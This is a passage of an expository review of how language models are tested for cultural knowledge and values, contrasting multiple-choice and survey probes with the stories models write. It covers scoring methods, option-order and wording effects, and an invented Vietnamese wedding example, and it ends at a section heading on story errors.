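# What multiple-choice and survey tests of culture miss about the texts language models write

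## What cultural tests ask and what generated text shows

Cultural evaluation studies how well language models handle the customs, values and ways of life of different peoples. In most of this research, researchers either ask a model questions with known answers and count the correct ones, or give it a value survey and compare its answers with those of a country's residents. Closed probes are test questions with fixed answer options or one short correct answer. Outside research, people mostly want longer texts from a model, such as a bedtime story or advice on a letter to a superior. Open-ended generation is text of free form and length that a model writes for a task. Researchers and developers often use a model's results on closed probes as a guide to the texts it will write, but it is not obvious that they should.

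### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the opening "The bride wore a", the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. A thousand-word story takes more than a thousand draws, and each one changes the probabilities for those that follow, so once the bride has a white dress, a church becomes more likely to appear than an ancestral altar.

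If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer chooses. Suppose that at T = 1 the model gives "white" 60%, "red" 30% and "green" 10%. At T = 0.7 the same scores yield about 69%, 26% and 5%. At T = 0.3 they yield 91%, 9% and almost nothing. Someone who reads ten stories at the lowest setting should expect nine white dresses, although nothing inside the network has changed.

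A model can write a different story each time it is given the same prompt, so a claim about what it tends to write needs many samples. Bhatt and Diaz (2024), in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, asked six models for children's stories and explanations addressed to people of 193 nationalities, and collected five responses per prompt at each temperature setting. They also checked that texts for different nationalities differed more than repeated texts for the same nationality, since the differences could otherwise have been sampling noise.

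A language model first learns to continue documents by training on a large number of them. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on example dialogues, then adjusting it so that the responses raters preferred become more probable. The resulting model answers questions directly, keeps to a requested format and declines some requests. Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Culture is Everywhere*, cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters favoured the middle of a satisfaction scale while Americans readily gave high scores, and they argue that such differences enter the feedback that developers train on. Post-training also does not guarantee consistency across tasks, so a model whose survey answers have moved closer to a country's average may still write the same kinds of stories as before.

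### Culture and its stand-ins

Bhatt and Diaz describe culture broadly as a shared collection of knowledge, values, practices, norms and beliefs that people express in behaviour and language. Anthropologists tend to distrust treating culture as a list like this. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) draws on Franz Boas, who argued against defining a people by a list of traits, and Clifford Geertz, who looked for culture in the meanings people attach to what they do and called for "thick description" of them. *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme from the anthropologist Leslie White, who located culture within people, between them, and in the objects they make. At a wedding, these would be the parents' ideas of a suitable match, the visits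 between the two families, and the dress.

No experimenter can put all of that into a prompt, so researchers use stand-ins. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 90 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that none explicitly defined culture. Instead, they defined it implicitly through their choice of dataset. Geographical region stood in for culture in 37 papers, language in 35, and both together in 17. The subject matter was also narrow. Of the 55 papers that focused on a domain of meaning, 25 dealt with emotions and values, and the survey found none on kinship, even though kinship organises much of social life.

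*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that a language can serve as a proxy for its dominant culture. It also acknowledges that French from France gets more attention than French from Senegal, and that Egyptians may well give their opinions online in English. Using a country as a proxy for a culture raises similar problems. AlKhamissi and colleagues point to one benchmark (a standard test set) that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and another that treats Arabic as the mark of a single "Middle Eastern culture". Adilazuarda and colleagues are less critical of such shortcuts. They call the usual contrast between "Western" and other cultures sociologically problematic but useful in practice, because it lets researchers show that models serve some populations worse than others.

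The habit has persisted through two more years of work. Wu, Chin and colleagues (2025) classified 105 benchmarks and found that region (37.9%) and language (28.9%) were still the most common ways of defining a cultural group. According to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), they also found that 97.1% focused on the majority. *CuBEs* (2026), a recent set of behavioural tests, also uses country as a proxy and warns that a single regional baseline can hide differences of class, gender, religion and ethnicity. A test item about "Vietnamese weddings" is in practice about the Kinh majority, and a Cham or Hmong family might not recognise the correct answer as theirs.

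### One wedding, three prompts

Researchers who test how a model handles a culture may be measuring different things. Some check whether it gets facts and customs right. Others measure survey alignment, which is how closely its survey answers match those of a country's human respondents. Still others study cultural representation, which is how a text depicts a people, place or practice. An invented example, a family wedding in Vietnam, shows how the three differ.

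| What the researcher is after | Prompt | What comes back | What a reader can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a population's values | "For an average person in Vietnam, parents' approval of a marriage partner is: (1) of utmost importance … (5) of very little or no importance" | A number | Which option the model selects, and how near it lies to the answers of Vietnamese respondents |
| Knowledge of facts and customs | "What colour is the bride's áo dài (long tunic) at a traditional Vietnamese wedding? (A) white (B) red (C) black (D) grey" | A letter | Whether the model picks the option that the test's author marked as correct |
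| Depiction | "Write a short story about a family wedding in Vietnam." | Several hundred words | Who tells the story and who makes the decisions; which rites, dishes and garments appear, and which are missing; how rich the family is and where it lives; what goes wrong, how it ends, and what the narrator stops to explain |

The two closed items are close to real ones. The survey question copies the form of prompts that Adilazuarda and colleagues reprint, including one about how important interesting work is to "an average Chinese". *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues, 2026) mentions the colour of a traditional wedding dress as a topic in GeoMLAMA, a test of everyday knowledge that varies by region.

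Suppose the model answers (1) and (B), and both match the answer key. It then writes a story about Lan, who lives in a village beside a lotus pond, puts on her red áo dài, and leaves the man her parents chose for a photographer from the city. The dress is right, but the plot treats the parents' approval as an obstacle to happiness, nobody brings the betel and areca that a groom's family traditionally offers, and the narrator explains what an áo dài is, which few readers in Vietnam would need. None of this contradicts the two answers. Vietnamese writers also write about runaway brides, and one story proves very little. But if forty out of fifty stories ended with the bride's escape, a reader would learn something about the model's default plots that the two answers could not show.

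Some cultural errors in generated stories involve small details and are harder to look up than errors in the plot. *JuICE* (2026), a collection of errors that native speakers marked in model-written texts, includes a story set in Bangladesh in which a character sits in a coffee shop, though a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. Another story, set in Indonesia, presents jasmine as a pleasant city smell, but Indonesian readers associate the scent with funerals and ceremonies. A fact-checker would pass both sentences, because Bangladesh has coffee shops and jasmine does smell pleasant. *JuICE* therefore relies on residents' judgement, and *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) likewise compares models' depictions of a culture with what people native to it expect.

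AlKhamissi and colleagues divide the field a little differently, into tests that frame culture as knowledge, as preference, as something people enact in a situation ("dynamics"), or as a source of bias. Depiction overlaps with the last two. Most of the prominent tests they discuss treat culture mainly as knowledge or preference, but they chose their 20 benchmarks by hand, so the finding describes only that selection. Their sorting is also debatable. They place BLEnD, a set of short-answer and multiple-choice questions about daily life, under dynamics as well as knowledge, though its questions seem to test mainly knowledge.

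Besides depiction, "representation" can mean a pattern of numbers inside the network that carries information while the model computes. Researchers study these patterns by examining the network's parts, whereas a reader of stories sees only the output. Adilazuarda and colleagues found no study of culture that had examined these internal patterns. Some have since appeared, including *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), which examines individual units of the network. That analysis uses existing cultural benchmarks, including closed probes, so it is still limited by what those benchmarks measure. A network may well encode the meaning of betel and areca and still produce fifty wedding stories that mention neither.

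### From having knowledge to using it

Long before language models existed, people who train diplomats, nurses and managers to work abroad saw that knowing about a culture differs from acting well in it. Nejadgholi and colleagues draw on three models of intercultural skill from that field. The first describes stages in how a person experiences difference, from denying it to integrating several perspectives. The second divides "cultural intelligence" into motivation, knowledge, reflection on one's own thinking, and behaviour. The third treats competence as a cycle in which attitudes, knowledge and skills lead to effective communication. The researchers removed everything that presupposes feelings or motives, kept what can show up in language, and arranged it into ordered levels.

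Its lowest level is cultural awareness, which means that the model gives accurate information about practices and norms. The next is cultural sensitivity, which concerns framing, such as whose perspective a response takes and what it treats as normal. The highest is cultural competence, the ability to adapt as a conversation goes on. In one example, a pupil asks a school chatbot why some communities prefer spiritual healing to clinical treatment. An aware answer describes the practices correctly, and a sensitive one does so without moralising. Then the pupil adds that her own community relies on herbal remedies and worries that modern medicine dismisses them. A competent chatbot adapts its tone and framing to what she has said while staying accurate.

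On this account, a high score on a cultural quiz demonstrates awareness, but the quiz doesn't test the other two levels. Bhatt and Diaz similarly distinguish knowing about a culture from being able to use that knowledge in communication. They call tests of knowledge alone "intrinsic" and tests within a realistic task "extrinsic".

The ladder has limits that matter for stories. Nejadgholi and colleagues built it by argument, not from data on language models, and they say that its levels overlap. The three models it draws on come mostly from workplaces, education and expatriate life, where the learner is an outsider. A Vietnamese woman who asks for help with a speech at her sister's wedding is an insider, so she fits the scheme less well. A language model also writes a story in one turn, with no chance to adapt later, so most of what a reader would object to in Lan's wedding falls on the middle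 rung.

### How much of the research reads free text

Adilazuarda and colleagues sort the experiments that observe only a model's output into two groups. In discriminative probing, the model picks an answer from a set, as in a multiple-choice test. In generative probing, it writes its own text, and researchers compare what it writes under different cultural conditions. They don't say in their discussion how many experiments fall into each group, but they report that most of the papers compared a model's answers with known correct ones in some way. They add that free text is less convenient to evaluate and may need manual inspection.

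"Generative" is also a narrower term than a newcomer might expect. The survey's definition refers to fill-in-the-blank prompts, and its main example is a project in which a model paired nationalities with traits, such as "Italians, Seductive". Such pairs reveal stereotypes but are very different from stories. Bhatt and Diaz wrote in mid-2024 that they knew of no earlier work on the subject that focused on open-ended text generation.

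*JuICE* describes a shift towards long-form text in cultural benchmarks, and seven of the nine earlier benchmarks it compares itself with evaluate long-form output. But those nine are a selection of relevant predecessors, and other recent accounts suggest that the shift is less widespread across the field. In September 2025, Oh and colleagues still called the "trivia-centered paradigm" the prevailing one. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026), a synthesis of more than 50 papers, lists "multiple-choice or Likert only" as the common shortcut and recommends combining closed items with open generation and qualitative error analysis. Likert items measure agreement on a graded scale.

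New tests often use realistic scenarios but still ask for short answers. For *CulturALL*, Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,610 questions based on everyday scenarios in 14 languages. They required answers "as brief as possible", with multiple choice as the fallback, so that a program could grade them. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tests models on the same 296 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. It collected 78,144 multiple-choice responses and 1,416 open-ended ones, about 55 to 1, and even the open-ended questions call for short answers.

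Much of the imbalance arises because multiple-choice answers are easier to grade than open-ended text. A script can grade seventy thousand multiple-choice answers in seconds, but people had to score the open-ended Igbo answers, and *JuICE* needed 44 native speakers to annotate 1,050 responses. Some researchers now collect both kinds of evidence from the same population. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) gathered value questionnaires from 924 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, along with 6,402 annotations of concrete situations. For most models and most cultures, though, nearly all the evidence comes from closed-ended tests.

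A model's answer to a closed question supports a claim about its open-ended writing only under certain conditions. To infer anything about wedding stories from the answer "(B) red", a researcher needs the model to give the same answer when the options change order or disappear. The model also has to mention the custom without being asked about it, perhaps in reply to a prompt in Vietnamese that never names Vietnam. And the custom has to matter to what readers would recognise as a Vietnamese wedding, which is doubtful for the colour of a tunic alone. Equally, a wrong answer does not show that a model will write badly about the culture. Adilazuarda and colleagues note that a biased default answer does not prove a model incapable of a culturally informed one under a better prompt. A model that gets the colour wrong might also still write a convincing wedding in which nobody's clothes come up.

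## How survey and multiple-choice tests score culture, and how question format changes the score

Most evaluations of cultural values still ask models survey questions, according to *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook*, which proposes measuring values in free writing instead. Experiments since 2023 have found that survey scores change when researchers reverse a scale, reword a question or stop requiring an answer.

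### From a questionnaire to a score

Most of these studies draw on one of two sources. One is the World Values Survey, which social scientists set up in 1981 and have used to ask nearly 400,000 people in almost 100 countries about religion, family, politics and trust. The other is a 24-item questionnaire by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Equations turn a country's answers into scores on six dimensions, including individualism and power distance (how far people accept unequal power).

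Several studies use only ten questions from the World Values Survey. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used these ten to place countries on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. The questions concern God, children's upbringing, abortion, national pride, authority, national priorities, happiness, homosexuality, petitions and trust in other people. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou note in *Break the Checkbox* (2025) that Inglehart and Welzel chose these ten because all four rounds of the survey had included them, and that they may not be the most sensitive measures.

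The next step is a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person. Later studies often reuse a template from *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, which specifies marital status, sex, region, country, age, education and social class. For example, it might describe a married 34-year-old woman from Hanoi with a secondary education who considers herself lower middle class. The original study based its personas on real respondents in Egypt and the United States, so it could compare each simulated answer with the real person's answer. The prompt then requires the model to choose one of the listed options, for instance by telling it to reply only with a number.

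Two scores are common. The hard score is the share of items on which the model's answer m exactly matches the human answer h. The soft score gives partial credit. On an item with k ordered options it is

soft score = 1 − |m − h| / (k − 1)

and researchers average it over the items. Suppose the human answer to the question about God is 9 on a ten-point scale and the model answers 6. The item adds nothing to the hard score, but it earns a soft score of 1 − 3/9, or 0.67. That looks respectable until one works out that a model picking numbers from 1 to 10 at random would average 0.59 on the same item. The mix of scales matters too. Missing by one step costs 0.11 on a ten-point scale and 0.33 on a four-point scale. On a question with two options, such as whether most people can be trusted, a miss costs everything and the soft score is the same as the hard one.

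Both scores treat a population as having a single answer. If half a country answers 1 and the other half 10, the mean is 5.5, and a model that always answers 5 scores as close to that country even though nobody there gave that answer. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) avoids this by comparing the full distribution of a model's answers with the distribution in the World Values Survey, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Across three model families, it found no consistent relationship between skill in a language and cultural alignment.

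Multiple-choice tests of cultural facts are scored more simply, by the share of correct answers. With four options, random guessing earns about 25%.

### The case for fixed questions

Survey tests are easy to grade and come with human data for comparison. A researcher who collects stories about weddings from a model has no equally broad human sample to compare them with, because nobody has asked 400,000 people in a hundred countries to write one. Every model also answers the same survey questions, so researchers can compare this year's model with last year's, or answers given in the role of an Egyptian with those given in the role of an American.

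The simulated survey of Egyptians and Americans found that models matched the answers of urban and highly educated respondents more closely than those of working-class and rural ones. This comparison was possible only because the survey had recorded each respondent's background.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) placed models from OpenAI's GPT series on the Inglehart–Welzel map and found them nearest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, found broadly the same pattern when they repeated the test with twelve models, including four Chinese ones. Two models refused too many questions to be placed, and the other ten all landed in the self-expression half of the map. Every question was in English, so it is still unclear whether the Chinese models would land in the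 same place if asked in Chinese.

### Why an answer does not determine a text

A closed probe estimates

p(answer | question, culture)

which is the probability of each possible answer when the prompt contains a given question and names a given culture. Cultural representation concerns a different distribution,

p(text | task, culture)

which covers every text the model might write for a task. What matters here is how this distribution changes when the culture changes and the task stays the same. For example, do brides run away more often in stories set in Vietnam than in stories set in France?

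The same network produces a model's survey answers and its stories, but from different prompts, and the distribution of answers does not determine the distribution of stories. Two models answering as a Vietnamese respondent could both rate parents' approval of a marriage as "of utmost importance" 80% of the time, and so get identical scores on that question. Yet the bride might escape in eight out of ten stories by one model and in one out of ten by the other.

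With people, survey researchers bridge this kind of gap by assuming a construct, an unobserved quality that the questions are meant to measure. A person who values family authority will tend to say so in an interview and also to act on it at home. Applied to a model, with v for the value, the assumption would look like this:

p(answer | question, culture) = Σ_v p(answer | question, v) · p(v | culture)

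p(text | task, culture) = Σ_v p(text | task, v) · p(v | culture)

If both lines held, a researcher could learn something about texts from answers, because p(v | culture) appears in both lines. But the researcher would need evidence that the same v affects both tasks, and would have to know how a given value shows up in a story. The second line is also too simple. Taken literally, it implies that two countries with the same values would get the same wedding stories, down to the food. Much of what a reader notices in a depiction, such as the lotus pond or the narrator's explanation of the áo dài, has little to do with any value on a questionnaire.

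The inference also depends on stable answers. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) argues that a model's answer should not change drastically when researchers alter a question but keep its meaning, since otherwise it is hard to say what the answer represents.

### Letters and positions

Models often choose certain options regardless of their content. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, including work by Zheng and colleagues on ordinary knowledge questions. On a balanced set of 1,000 items, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 favoured C, at 32.3%. This bias comes more from the letter than from the option's position in the list, since the imbalance shrank considerably when the researchers removed the letters. A model that favours B could therefore choose the correct answer, "(B) red", to a question about Vietnamese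 wedding dress without knowing anything about the subject.

Newer models still have this problem. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) presented pairs of responses to everyday and moral dilemmas in both orders. Position affected the choice in all 18 model configurations that gave enough usable answers. The typical bias was about two percentage points towards the response labelled A, but individual configurations ranged from 11 points against A to 16 points in its favour.

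Rating scales have a similar weakness. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the scale shifted one model's average responses by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, even after the answers were converted back. The model had only 3.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and the study suggests that its small size is one reason the shift was so large.

### Forced choices and free opinions

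The comparison between forced and free answers goes back to Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who studied political opinions in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents can agree or disagree, strongly or not, but cannot stay neutral. Röttger and colleagues found twelve earlier studies that gave the test to language models, and ten of these used prompts that pushed the model to pick an option.

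"Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?" first tests ten models without forcing them to choose an answer. Four gave no valid answer at all, and even the most compliant one failed to choose on about a quarter of the propositions. Among 100 of these invalid replies, 95 stressed that the model could not hold opinions and 63 argued both sides. The paper then adds pressure in stages, ending with a prompt in which the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die if the model refused to choose. Some models complied more under threat, while the Llama 2 models stopped answering. The paper argues that drawing conclusions from the side a model takes seems unjustified if the model would normally not take one.

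Small changes in wording also changed the models' answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when prompted for its "thoughts", but disagreed when prompted for its "view". Rewording the prompt reversed its answer on 23 of the 62 propositions, and a Mistral model's answer on 14.

In the last experiment, the researchers asked these two models to write about each proposition, for example in a blog post, and to take a clear stance. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing or disagreeing, and its labels matched those of human annotators almost perfectly on a sample of 200. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when it chose from a list and mostly disagreed when it wrote freely. The Mistral model did the same on 23. No proposition moved in the other direction. This one-sided pattern may partly reflect a general habit of disagreeing in essays, so it doesn't necessarily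 mean that the model takes a new political position on each issue.

The models' positions also changed with the prompt in free writing. GPT-3.5's essays contradicted each other on 13 propositions and the Mistral model's on 10, so researchers cannot treat the essays as the models' true opinions and use them to correct the multiple-choice answers. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models on the kinds of requests users actually make and limiting each conclusion to the setting tested.

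### Ten questions in four formats

Kabir and colleagues applied the same idea to culture. They gave the ten map questions and Hofstede's questionnaire to five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1), which answered in the roles of people from Germany, Bangladesh and the United States. Some of the models also answered as people from the Philippines. Each question came in four formats with decreasing levels of constraint, apart from the reversal of the scale. The item on abortion shows the differences:

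| Format | What the prompt asks | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forced closed-style | How acceptable abortion is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always) | A number only |
| Forced reverse order | How justifiable abortion is, from 1 (always) to 10 (never) | A number only |
| Forced open-ended | An opinion on the proposition that abortion is always justifiable | Free text that takes a clear stance |
| Fully unconstrained | An opinion on the same proposition | Free text, with an invitation to speak freely |

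Reversing the scale lowered GPT-4o's hard score for Bangladesh from 80 to 40 when the prompts were in English. The test has only ten items, so this drop means the model matched the human answer on four fewer questions. Chance could account for some of the drop, since the models ran at a temperature of 0.7 and the main text reports no repeated runs. If exactly four items switched between matching and not matching, and each was equally likely to switch in either direction, all four would switch in the same direction one time in eight.

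The reversed version also changed the wording of some items, including the abortion item, where "acceptable" became "justifiable". The result therefore shows that a ten-item score is fragile, but not that order alone caused the drop. In most cases, however, reversal raised the soft score, by between 3% and 15%, so a researcher has no obvious way to decide which order gives the right score.

Kabir and colleagues say the free formats bring models closer to the human data, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that format changes the score. On Hofstede's dimensions, GPT-4o's correlation with the figures for Bangladesh rose from 0.61 in the closed format to 0.89 in the freest one, both in English. But each correlation is based on only six points, one per dimension. The comparisons across countries cover only three countries, which a model would rank perfectly by chance one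 time in six. For Germany, the two free formats in English produced negative correlations in six of ten cases. On the World Values Survey questions, free and forced formats did about equally well for Bangladesh and the Philippines.

Some open-ended answers matched none of the survey's options. Models playing a German or an American often called belief in God a private matter or said abortion was up to the woman concerned. They never avoided a question this way when playing Bangladeshis or Filipinos. Kabir and colleagues think these evasions accurately reflect societies that value individual autonomy. That is possible, but real Germans and Americans answered the survey with a number, so the models may have been reproducing an idea of how a tolerant Westerner talks.

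GPT-4o scored the free answers by assigning each one to an original survey option, and two of the researchers checked its decisions without knowing which model had written each answer. The researchers often found it difficult to place hedged replies on a ten-point scale, while GPT-4o did so readily. This scoring also discards nearly everything in the text. One reply from a German persona explains that religion gives many people community and comfort, then adds that "Germany has a rich history of religious diversity". That seems an odd thing for a German to tell an interviewer, but the analysis records the whole reply as a single number, or as a zero if no option fits. The experiment compares ways of asking a survey question and does not study the texts themselves.

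### Three assumptions behind a score

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) sets three conditions for calling a model "aligned" with a culture. The model's answers should stay the same when only the presentation changes (stability). Its agreement with the culture on a few issues should predict agreement on others (extrapolation). A prompt should be able to make it answer as people from a given country do (steerability). The paper tests all three conditions on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, mostly at temperature 0 and with three runs per question.

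The stability test used 180 opinion questions with four-point scales and human answers from 15 countries. The format was changed by reversing the order of the options or by requesting the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and changing the format often shifted a model's answers by more than that.

That benchmark is small, which helps to explain the result. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so the benchmark of 0.114 is about a third of a step. A model that moved one step in the same direction on a third of the questions would shift as far as countries typically differ. Because national averages are so close together, a test has to be very precise to tell them apart.

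A second experiment looked for values that the models did not state outright. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters in opposing tones along each of Hofstede's dimensions, such as individualist and collectivist, which gave 600 pairs. The models then rated the letters. Asking for reasons before the rating had the largest effect, 0.770 on long-term versus short-term orientation, but only 0.015 on power distance. Changing the number of points on the scale never had an effect above 0.09. Changing the role in the prompt between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach had effects of up to 0.367. Khan and colleagues regard these roles as trivially different, which is debatable, since an applicant and a manager may reasonably want different things from a letter.

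To test extrapolation, they had the models answer Hofstede's questionnaire for 65 countries and clustered the countries, first using all six dimensions and then using every smaller selection. Clusters based on one or two dimensions matched the full clusters little better than random groupings would. Agreement inevitably rose with the number of dimensions, because larger selections share more data with the full set. The pattern was much the same with real national scores. Individualism is a poor guide to a country's other values whether the answers come from people or from a model, so researchers have little reason to generalise from a few survey items to "Vietnamese culture". However, each model answered for only 13 countries, so differences between models may have affected the clusters.

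Steering did not bring the models close to human answers. With the persona template from the Egyptian and American study, models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as countries' answers were from one another. An automatically optimised prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94. On this measure, people in some other country would be a better stand-in for Nigerians than a model playing a Nigerian. Part of the gap may be arithmetic, because a country's figure summarises many people and, if it is a mean, will tend to sit near the middle of the scale, while a model at temperature 0 gives a single option. Other work finds that steering often helps. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, naming the country improved alignment for most countries and territories, but failed to improve it or made it worse for 19–29% of them.

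Khan and colleagues also show how a forced choice can produce a striking result. Mazeika and colleagues had concluded that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries in pairs on a four-point scale and also found unequal preferences, but when they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it every time. One design decision can therefore reverse the finding. The unequal preferences may still be real, because a neutral option can hide a tendency. Khan and colleagues do not regard survey tests as fundamentally invalid, and they suggest that researchers register their designs in advance.

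### What better survey practice repairs

Survey researchers have long known that order and wording influence people too. To compensate, they can show half the respondents a reversed scale, ask a question in several versions, and average the results. The criticisms above might therefore apply only to careless testing. Some testing has certainly been careless. Of 25 earlier studies that Libovický lists in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026), 22 asked only for categorical answers and seven sampled one answer per question.

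The remedies work on some of the problems. When *DiSCo* (2026) rotated the answer options through four orders, most models chose each letter between 20% and 30% of the time. Repeating the question is less useful. In one analysis that Didenko and colleagues cite, going from one repeat to twenty raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. Repetition averages out random variation but doesn't remove a model's preference for a particular letter, so researchers who can run only a limited number of queries do better to vary the order.

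Didenko and colleagues also provide good evidence that models keep a similar ranking when the format changes. They gave twenty models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible options, and varied the topic and the role the model played. For eleven models, they also varied the language (English or Russian) and the temperature. Absolute scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the rankings stayed much more similar than chance would produce.

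This suggests that a researcher can sometimes tell which of two models leans more secular, but not how secular either one is. Even the ranking needs some caution, because the main run kept the options in a fixed order, and the option that counts towards the score came second in 129 of the 141 items that an automatic check could classify. A model with a steady preference for second options would therefore rank high throughout. A pilot study found no substantial order effect, but no record of its size remains. No people answered these scenarios, so a researcher cannot use the ranking to tell which country a model resembles.

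Averaging over option orders can also remove most of the apparent preference from a model's answers. If a model always picks the letter A, rotating the options makes it appear to choose every answer equally often, like a population with no majority view. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reports a similar pattern in 43 models' answers to 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau demographic survey. When averaged over option orders, the models' answers moved towards an even spread.

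This could explain some earlier reports of alignment without any real match between model and country. Suppose that one country divides 30, 25, 25 and 20% over four options, and another 70, 20, 7 and 3%. A model that answers at random would have to change 5% of its answers to match the first country and 45% to match the second, so it would seem to represent the first much better despite having no connection with either. Many of the 43 models were small or had not gone through post-training. The answers of post-trained models varied more from question to question, and those of post-trained models above 70 billion parameters came somewhat closer to the census. Averaging may therefore recover more from current models. But in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), using three different option orders changed the choices of all six models, and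 none of the orders made the results similar to those of people.

More recent models have not made the problem go away. Nguyen and Ahmad compared the noise in each model's answers with the differences between models, using the ratio

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers over ten repeats, σ_prompt is the standard deviation over 30 wordings, and σ_culture is the spread of average answers across the twelve models. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. Switching from a neutral to a friendly or combative tone moved one model by 2.4 units on the cultural map, about the distance between some countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in the set, changed its original answer on homosexuality in 25 of 29 alternative wordings. The ratio is a rough guide because its denominator shrinks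 when models agree with one another, which can push the ratio above 1 even for a fairly steady model.

Averaging doesn't help when a model declines to answer. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on abortion and homosexuality in all 30 wordings, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic, refused the one on national pride. These questions are among those that best separate cultures on the map. Nguyen and Ahmad tried rewording the question about God to avoid refusals, but found their version noisier than the official one.

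Careful technique can improve a model's score even when its answers still don't relate to one another as people's do. Libovický gave 143 World Values Survey questions to four models with seven to nine billion parameters, and recommends letting models reason before they answer and drawing dozens of samples. With both techniques, a Mistral model came about as close to average American answers as Western countries come to one another. Libovický also measured how answers to different questions correlate. People who want religion to play a larger part in society, for example, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Across runs, the pattern of correlations in the model's answers was 1.62 from the American pattern on Libovický's measure, compared with 0.64 to 0.95 between human populations.

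Meyer and colleagues, whose study Didenko and colleagues summarise, found that 56 models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. People who agree with a statement tend to disagree with its opposite, and on 29 psychological questionnaires their scores for the two kinds of item correlated at between −0.69 and −0.82. The models' scores correlated positively, at between 0.61 and 0.81. Reversing the scale did not change the models' tendency to agree. A model can agree with both kinds of item very consistently, which is why Nguyen and Ahmad insist that passing a reliability check does not show that the answers measure culture.

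Even a perfectly reliable questionnaire would estimate only p(answer | question, culture). Chetvergov and colleagues give some idea of how far texts can diverge from questionnaire answers, though for personal values rather than national cultures. They collected ratings, choices with the options in both orders, and free answers for the same situations, and inferred a profile of ten values from each. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, but only 0.50 between choices and free answers. The second figure is a rough estimate, because it depends on the software that inferred values from the text and no model met the study's own standard for coverage. The models were at least writing about the dilemmas they had also judged, whereas a prompt for a wedding story doesn't mention parents' approval, and the model may never bring it up.

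## Answering a cultural question and using the knowledge in a text

Wedding hosts in Odisha, a state in eastern India, do not usually serve pakhala, a dish of fermented rice. A language model put it on the menu of a wedding feast with dalma, a lentil curry, and an annotator who knew the region marked the mistake. Researchers then used the mistake to write a test question about which of three Odia dishes, dalma, pakhala or chhena poda, is typically not served at wedding feasts.

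The question helps whoever answers it by mentioning the wedding, narrowing a whole cuisine to three dishes, and revealing that one of them is out of place. A model writing a story gets none of these cues, yet its choice of dishes has to reflect that weddings have their own menu. A phrase like "traditional Odia cuisine" probably makes the region's best-known dishes likely to come next, whether or not they suit the occasion. The model may have learned the rule about pakhala and still break it, because the rule has too little influence on the probabilities of the next words.

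A wrong detail can therefore come from missing knowledge or from knowledge that the model did not use. *CultureForest* (2026), a test of reasoning about cultural norms, separates the two with a formula. Each of its questions depends on three norms. If K is the share of those norms that a model knows, and Y = 1 stands for a correct answer, then

P(Y = 1) = Σ_k P(K = k) · P(Y = 1 | K = k)

P(K = k) describes the model's knowledge, and P(Y = 1 | K = k) describes how well it uses that knowledge. The researchers estimate both by checking each norm separately. In another run, they include the norms in the prompt so that all models start with the same knowledge. Doing something similar for stories requires finding an error and then checking whether the model that made it has knowledge of the relevant fact.

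### Errors in 540 stories

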